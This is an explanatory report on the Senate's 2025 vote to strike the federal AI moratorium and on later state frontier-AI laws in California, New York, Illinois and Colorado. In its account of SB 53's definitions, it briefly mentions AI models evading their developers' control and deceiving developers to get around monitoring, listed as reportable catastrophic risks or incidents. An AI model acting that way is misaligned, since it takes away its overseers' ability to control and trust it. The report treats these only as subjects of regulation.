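# What the Defeat of the 2025 AI Moratorium Meant for State AI Laws in California, Colorado and Elsewhere

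## What the moratorium would have barred, and which state laws it would have frozen

On July 1, 2025, the United States Senate voted 99–1 to strike from a budget bill the provision known as the AI moratorium, which would have kept states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Congress had passed very little law on AI, so state legislatures had passed their own statutes on hiring software, chatbots, deepfakes (AI fakes of a person's face or voice) and much else. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, counted nearly 100 state AI laws that stayed in force after the vote, with almost 1,000 more pending.

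Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar state rules on an entire subject. Congress often preempts state rules by writing a national rule to replace them, but the moratorium came with no such rule. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. They instead put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, which moved through Congress by budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. However, the Byrd Rule bars anything that is not budgetary in substance from reconciliation bills, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. A flat ban on enforcing state law is not obviously budgetary, and much of the redrafting in June 2025 was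 an effort to tie the moratorium to the budget.

### The ban and its exceptions

The House of Representatives passed its version of the moratorium on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The text, archived by AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. The ban would have applied to every state, whether or not it benefited from that money.

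The moratorium would have barred only the enforcement of state AI laws, so legislatures could still have passed them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

The ban's reach depended on three definitions. An AI model was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI. The broadest definition, of an automated decision system, covered any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human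 decision. A decades-old statistical formula for calculating credit scores fits that definition, even if it uses no modern AI.

The House text exempted state laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption, for instance by simplifying permits. It also exempted laws that put no substantive requirement on AI concerning design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees. Such a requirement could stand if federal law imposed it, or if it came from a generally applicable law that treated AI like other systems doing a comparable job. Fees had to be reasonable and cost-based. States could also enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this exception shortly before passage, partly to protect laws against child sexual abuse material.

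The House text joined its conditions for exemption, which covered a law's purpose, requirements and fees, with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. An ordinary fraud statute would have failed the purpose condition because it does not exist to speed the adoption of AI. Supporters plainly did not intend this result. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states would be free to use consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically.

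### From a ban to a condition on money

The House ban would probably have broken the Byrd Rule, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal grants. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributed the change to the need for a favorable ruling. The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that pays for internet lines through the states. Cruz's text added $500 million to the program.

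TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the first Senate draft, from June 5. The draft kept the ten-year period and nearly all of the House's definitions but dropped the exception for criminal penalties. A state could refuse to comply, but it would then receive no BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back grants already awarded, putting the state's whole broadband program at risk.

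Cruz released a revised text on June 25, now calling the moratorium a "temporary pause". His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as voluntary, saying that only states that accepted part of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

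Cantwell's staff read the same text and found the full $42.45 billion at stake. Cantwell's memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, uses Utah as its example. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would lay the cables. The June 25 text blocked BEAD money for any state or "any other subgrantee" out of compliance, and did not limit this to the new funds. Utah has a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. To release its $317 million, the state would have had to certify that it was not enforcing that law, even if it never asked for any of the new money. If it declined, the Commerce Department could have canceled the award and offered it again with the conditions attached.

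The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, read the bill in much the same way. It pointed to a social media post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, praised the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI". An optional grant worth about 1 percent of the program could hardly create such a standard.

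The critics had the stronger argument about this text, and the parliamentarian's next decision supports that view. She reopened her review, and on June 27 Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied solely to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). A new draft followed the same day, and the Center for American Progress, which opposed the provision, acknowledged that the draft addressed nearly every BEAD problem the center had raised.

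Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI explained in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that, under the earlier text, a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose all its BEAD funding, not just the new part. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) described the same clause as still in place on June 30. Cantwell also argued that Lutnick could force the new money on states by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it. Cruz's office said this was wrong. The draft's wording favors Cruz, but Cantwell was worried about how an official with wide discretion might apply it.

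So, on paper, a state such as California could have refused the new money and kept all its AI laws and its existing BEAD money. It would have given up a share of $475 million, since the draft set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk contracts. Split evenly among fifty states, that comes to about $9.5 million each, a small fraction of what Utah was already due to receive. Reason's figure of nearly 100 laws is therefore the most that the vote could have saved from this version, which would have frozen them all only if every state with an AI law had taken the money.

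States that accepted the grants might have had to answer to AI companies in court as well as to the Commerce Department. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought private parties could probably enforce the pause, because its central sentence forbade enforcement outright, without making the loss of grants the only penalty. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private parties sue to block state rules. A company that expected a state to sue it could ask a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, or it could wait for the lawsuit and raise the pause as a defense. Arnold and Bullock saw a problem with this under the Byrd Rule, which required the pause to be a necessary condition of the spending. A right to sue for companies outside the grant agreement is hard to describe that way. As far as they could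 tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on the question.

### The five-year draft

Four Republicans could still remove the narrower version if every Democrat voted to strike it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already opposed it. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz tried to win back Blackburn's support. Their draft, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years. It also replaced the "and" with an "or", so that a generally applicable law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt.

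The draft's examples of such laws were those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it protected them only where they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving their broader purposes, a test that no earlier version included.

Supporters thought the wording harmless. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only spelled out what the general exception already covered, and predicted that states would stretch the exception to regulate AI under other names. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in a second commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, disagreed. A comma separates the burden test from the list before it, which suggests that the test applies to every item on the list. A law against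 AI imitations of singers burdens AI companies far more than anyone else, so it might well fail the test. They also expected years of litigation over what "disproportionate" meant, which is hard to dispute.

Blackburn withdrew her support for the deal on June 30. According to Axios (2025), she said the language could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws before it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision, and Cruz pulled the compromise. The proposed pause was therefore back to ten years when the Senate voted on the amendment, some time after 4 a.m. on July 1.

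The result was less settled than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Yet Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. Opposition outside the Senate was broad. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Cantwell's side, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement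 Moratorium For Now*.

### The laws at risk

Two lists from June 2025 show which state laws the moratorium threatened. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Iskandar Haykel (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated sixteen laws by how likely the House text and the first Senate draft were to void them. Haykel rated six "likely", eight "possible" and two "unlikely". Cantwell's staff compiled a longer list with less grading. Both lists come from opponents of the moratorium, who had an incentive to read it broadly, although Haykel acknowledged that preemption could in principle help small companies and explained the doubts about most of the laws rated "possible".

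| State or local law | What it does | Haykel | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Likely void | Barred |
| California AB 2013 | Makes developers publish information on training data | Likely void | Barred |
| California SB 942 | Requires marks on AI-made content and a free detection tool | Likely void | Barred |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Requires some businesses to disclose use of generative AI | Likely void | Barred |
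| Illinois HB 3773 | Forbids discriminatory use of AI in employment and requires notice | Likely void | Not listed |
| Profiling opt-outs in privacy laws | Let consumers refuse automated profiling | Possibly void (Texas) | Barred (17 states) |
| Civil liability for election deepfakes | Lets candidates sue or regulators fine | Possibly void (Wisconsin) | Barred (Washington, Montana, Arizona) |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Protects a person's voice from imitation | Possibly void | Possibly barred |
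| City bans on rent-setting algorithms | Stop landlords from using shared pricing software | Not rated | Barred |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | Limits state agencies' own use of AI | Unlikely | Barred |

Texas belongs on the list too. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in June, too late to appear in either inventory. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), the law would likely have put Texas's share of the new money at risk. Texas, Cruz's home state, would have had to choose between taking the grant and enforcing the law.

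Cantwell's staff expected state privacy laws to survive except where they deal with automated decisions, as in the right to opt out of profiling. Under the House text, prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges under state deepfake laws, but victims could not have relied on a state law that created a civil claim. The Senate drafts had no criminal exception, so prosecutions could have continued only under the exception for generally applicable laws.

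Some of the opponents' examples are weak. In the Senate Commerce Committee release *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*, Cantwell's office warned that the five-year draft would block robocall laws, including a 1981 Arkansas ban, arguing that automatic dialers count as AI. But the federal definition of AI that the moratorium borrowed covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A machine that calls a list of phone numbers and plays a recording does not obviously do any of these.

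Supporters consistently read the moratorium more narrowly. Courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that clear, and the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that this presumption might limit the ban to laws directly about AI. Under that reading, the privacy opt-outs would probably have survived, as perhaps would New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors, which Haykel rated "possible". The Colorado, Utah and California laws at the top of the table regulate AI directly, so they would have been frozen under either reading.

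### Three laws put to the test

The moratorium would clearly have covered California's AB 2013, which from January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The law regulates AI systems, and the commercial ones circulate in interstate commerce. The exception for laws that ease deployment would not have applied, because AB 2013's purpose is disclosure. The law also imposes a documentation requirement, one of the kinds the text lists, and no federal law imposes the same one. It is not generally applicable, since it covers only generative AI, so the new protections in the five-year draft would not have covered it either. Under the Senate versions, California could have avoided the freeze by refusing the federal money.

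It is harder to say whether the moratorium would have frozen Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security). Tennessee already gave people a right to control commercial use of their identity, and in 2024 it extended that right to the voice, whether real or simulated. Haykel saw that the answer depends on whether a court examines the 2024 amendment alone, which looks like an AI law, or the whole amended statute, which looks like a general property right with a loophole closed. The Senate Commerce Committee promised in *ICYMI: Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision* that laws on likeness and publicity rights were safe. Tennessee could also have argued that it makes no difference whether software or a human mimic produces an imitation. Still, Haykel rated Illinois's HB 3773 "likely" to fall although it too amends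 a general statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act, so the whole-statute argument was far from a sure defense. Under the five-year draft, the ELVIS Act would also have had to pass the burden test, which Arnold and Bullock expected it to fail.

The two inventories differ on New Hampshire's HB 1688, which bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate or discriminate against the public and from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces without a warrant. Haykel thought the moratorium was unlikely to block the law, because it does not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Cantwell's staff said a state could still govern AI it builds for itself, but not commercial AI it buys.

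The wording supports Cantwell's staff. In the moratorium, "entered into interstate commerce" describes the AI system, not the conduct that a law restricts, so a facial recognition product from an out-of-state vendor has entered interstate commerce no matter who uses it. Haykel came close to this view on a Maine law against government facial surveillance, rating it "possible" because it also forbids agreements with outside parties. The best argument for New Hampshire is that a state restricting how its own agencies use software is acting as a customer, and it is hard to call that regulating the software.

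## New laws after the vote: California, New York and Illinois

After the Senate struck the moratorium, three large states enacted laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The California and New York bills were already moving through their legislatures while the moratorium was pending in Congress, so the order of events alone does not show that the vote cleared the way for all three laws.

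### How SB 53 became a transparency bill

California had tried to regulate frontier developers before. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The bill would have required developers to include a way to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to propose a policy based on evidence. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on June 17, two weeks before the Senate vote.

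The report mainly argued that developers know far more about the risks of their models than anyone else does. Tobacco companies had once been in the same position and hid what they knew about cancer. The group recommended public disclosure, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and third-party risk assessments.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started out much smaller. The version that the California Senate passed 37–0 on May 28, 2025 dealt mainly with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On July 8, a week after the vote in Washington, Wiener rewrote it to make developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 and it became law on September 29, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The final Senate vote was no longer unanimous,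 and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives it as 29–8.

The working group's report explains the rewrite of SB 53 better than the moratorium's defeat does. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its July analysis, traced the bill's main parts to the report's recommendations. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, pointed out in its July press release that the new text followed the moratorium's defeat. But the state Senate had approved the earlier version six days after the US House passed the moratorium, so the proposal had not kept California from legislating.

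There was a fair argument that the earlier May text would have survived the moratorium, because a rule protecting employees who report dangers regulates AI only indirectly. That argument was much harder to make for the July text, which imposed documentation requirements on AI models and on nothing else. The July text also relied on civil penalties, so the House's exception for criminal laws would not have applied. The House's moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 until about July 2035.

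Enforcing SB 53 would have cost California its federal broadband money under the first Senate draft, but only its small share of the new grants under the version that the Senate struck. It seems very unlikely that California would have given up the law to keep that share.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

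A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using the models inside the company.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

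- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could publish a weak one and still comply. But once the framework is public, the company has to follow it or face a fine. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

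Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer has to list little more than basics, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer has to summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

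Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

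The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that it has broken the law's disclosure rules or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

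SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but don't face these fines.

### What the legislature took out

SB 53 became much weaker between July and September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes in a second analysis, dated September 11.

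| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
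| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Technology department advises the legislature |

The biggest loss was the audit requirement. The Assembly committee added it a week after Wiener's July 8 text, with his agreement, because the working group had called third-party assessment essential. An outside auditor would have checked each year whether a developer was following its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. The committee delayed the requirement to 2030 because few qualified auditors existed. It compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam, and the final law leaves companies largely to assess themselves.

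Contractors who test models for developers also lost their protection. They may be the first to see a dangerous capability, but under the final text they cannot use SB 53's whistleblower rules if a developer retaliates.

KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It added that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. Without a law, it argued, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

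The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They said a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also warned that hackers or foreign governments might get hold of the regular reports on internal risks.

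The critics' best argument was that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, an example from the working group's report. The working group had advised against thresholds based on company size, so the legislature departed from the report it was supposed to be carrying out on this point as well as on audits.

Critics who think SB 53 requires too little can point to Anthropic's letter, because if the leading companies already published frameworks and risk assessments, the law mostly requires them to continue. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The Assembly committee itself called the enforcement rules "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047. Still, large developers can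 no longer legally drop their safety policies in California without explanation, which they could do before SB 53.

### SB 53 in force, and California's other AI laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public still cannot see much of the information collected under it, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor its first anonymized summary of incidents on January 1, 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. The incident count could be low even if much had gone wrong, because the law's definition of an incident leaves out most thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody.

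The frameworks are easier to inspect because large developers must post them online. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar policies before SB 53 existed, so finding their frameworks online in 2026 is little evidence of what the law changed. Better evidence would be how a company justifies weakening its framework, or whether California fines a company for breaking one.

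SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that autumn, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by violations sue. AB 489 forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 853 gave companies more time to comply with SB 942, the law on marking AI-made content, by moving its start from January to August 2026. Most of these laws single out AI, so the House text would have put them at risk too.

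### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while the moratorium was still before the US Senate, so the Senate vote cannot explain why the bill passed. But the moratorium's defeat let Governor Kathy Hochul decide whether to sign the bill without wondering if the state could enforce it.

The bill she received was tougher than SB 53. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it defined incidents more broadly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers would have had to report the theft or escape of model weights, or a critical failure of technical controls, whenever this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

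Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it to be closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one that borrows most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident and lowered its maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

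The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, still differs from California's SB 53. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. California allows 15 days, which gives companies more time to investigate, but New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of responding while the problem is still unfolding. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

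New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement is effectively a registration. It names the company's major owners and contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Late filers can be fined $1,000 a day, and registered developers share the cost of running the program. The office can write regulations and may consider requiring further reports, such as information after an incident. California's final text gives no agency a comparable general power.

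The House moratorium would have blocked enforcement of both the original and amended RAISE Acts. The House text allowed reasonable, cost-based fees, which might have included New York's charges, but it would still have blocked the duties those charges pay for. Under the Senate's final version, New York could have kept the law by turning down its share of the new broadband money.

### Illinois brings back the audits

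Of the three laws, the Illinois law has the weakest connection to the vote. In January 2025, SB 315 contained only technical changes to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. The Illinois Senate replaced the whole text with an AI bill in May 2026 and passed it on May 21. The House passed it on May 29, more than ten months after the vote in Washington. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation but had been unwilling.

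By then Illinois could draw on the California and New York laws, and its definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident closely follow theirs.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
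| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, two years earlier than California had planned to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the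 developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

In these audits, the auditor has to decide whether the developer substantially followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and whether its internal controls work. The act does not require the auditor to certify that a model is safe, and a company with a poor framework can still comply. But an auditor could catch a company that promises careful testing and then skips it, which is hard for an outsider to detect from published documents alone.

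Illinois's audits may have an effect beyond the state, because a company can use much the same framework in all three states. An auditor working under Illinois law will often be checking promises that the company also made to California and New York. Dougherty (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market.

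The House moratorium would have prevented Illinois from enforcing SB 315, including its audit requirement, until about 2035. Under the Senate's final version, the state would have had to choose between enforcing the act and taking its share of the new broadband grants.

Under SB 315, if Congress or a federal agency adopts suitable rules, Illinois can let developers comply with those instead of the state's own. The federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires. New York's version of this clause covers only incident reports.

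## Colorado's AI Act: delayed, challenged in court and replaced

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI. The House moratorium would have suspended the law, but the Senate voted the moratorium down. Colorado's legislature then delayed the law, and in May 2026 repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one before any company had to comply. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, added AI laws after the moratorium's defeat.

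### What the 2024 Act would have required

Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person's job, housing, credit, health care, education or similar necessity. The Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unequal impact on a protected group as well as unequal treatment, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). A company could therefore have broken the law without meaning to discriminate.

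The law would have required developers of high-risk systems and deployers, the businesses or agencies using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out specific duties, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

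Suppose a Denver retailer buys software that scores job applications. The software company, as developer, would have had to give the retailer the documents needed to assess the tool's impact. It would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it discovered that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

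The retailer, as deployer, would have needed a risk management program, an impact assessment of the tool and a yearly check for discrimination. It would also have had to tell applicants about the tool. A rejected applicant could have corrected wrong personal data, such as a missing job, and appealed to a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. If the retailer found that the tool had discriminated, for example against older applicants, it too would have had 90 days to report this to the attorney general. The assessment and the yearly check were the duties most likely to uncover discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only their own case and not the pattern across thousands.

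The Act had critics on both sides. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, thought the definition of AI could cover all software. The association also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether the tool had discriminated. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the enforcement provisions very weak and the exemption for small businesses far too broad, but thought the bill was as good as he could hope for.

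### Why the start date moved

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Act on May 17, 2024 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, which DLA Piper (2024) quotes, he objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", when discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct. Federal employment law already allowed some claims over unintended effects, so for hiring the Act was less of a departure than Polis implied. He also disliked the "complex compliance regime", and asked legislators to improve the Act before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

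Legislators tried to amend the Act in the regular session of 2025 with Senate Bill 318. According to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, the bill would have delayed the Act until 2027, narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, removed some reporting duties and exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue. Legislators shelved it in May, the same month the US House passed the moratorium.

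Polis supported the moratorium. His office told the Reason Foundation that he favored preempting state law "for several years" to give Congress time to write national consumer protections. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among the attorneys general who opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports state AI laws.

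Polis's position matters because the Senate's final version left the choice to each state. Colorado's governor wanted a pause on state AI laws, so the state was more likely than California to take the broadband money, although Weiser and many legislators would probably have objected. The Senate vote may therefore have done more to preserve Colorado's Act in 2025 than to protect California's law.

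After the vote, the Act was still due to take effect in February 2026, and Congress was no longer about to freeze it. Polis called a special session in August, partly to amend the Act. Legislators again failed to agree on amendments and only postponed the start to June 30, 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado* dates the postponement to August 28. The vote made a state fix more urgent, but Polis and the technology industry had been asking for changes since 2024, and Senate Bill 318 had already failed when the U.S. Senate voted.

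### The lawsuit

Polis convened a task force that spent about six months looking for a compromise, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. On March 17, 2026, the task force proposed dropping many of the Act's duties and focusing on transparency and notice, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

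On April 9, before legislators had turned the proposal into a bill, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the Act. Cooper and colleagues summarize xAI's four constitutional claims. xAI argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak and by favoring some viewpoints over others, burdened commerce between states, left key terms too vague, and denied people equal protection of the law. xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the training data law. The trial court refused to block AB 2013 while that case went on, and xAI appealed.

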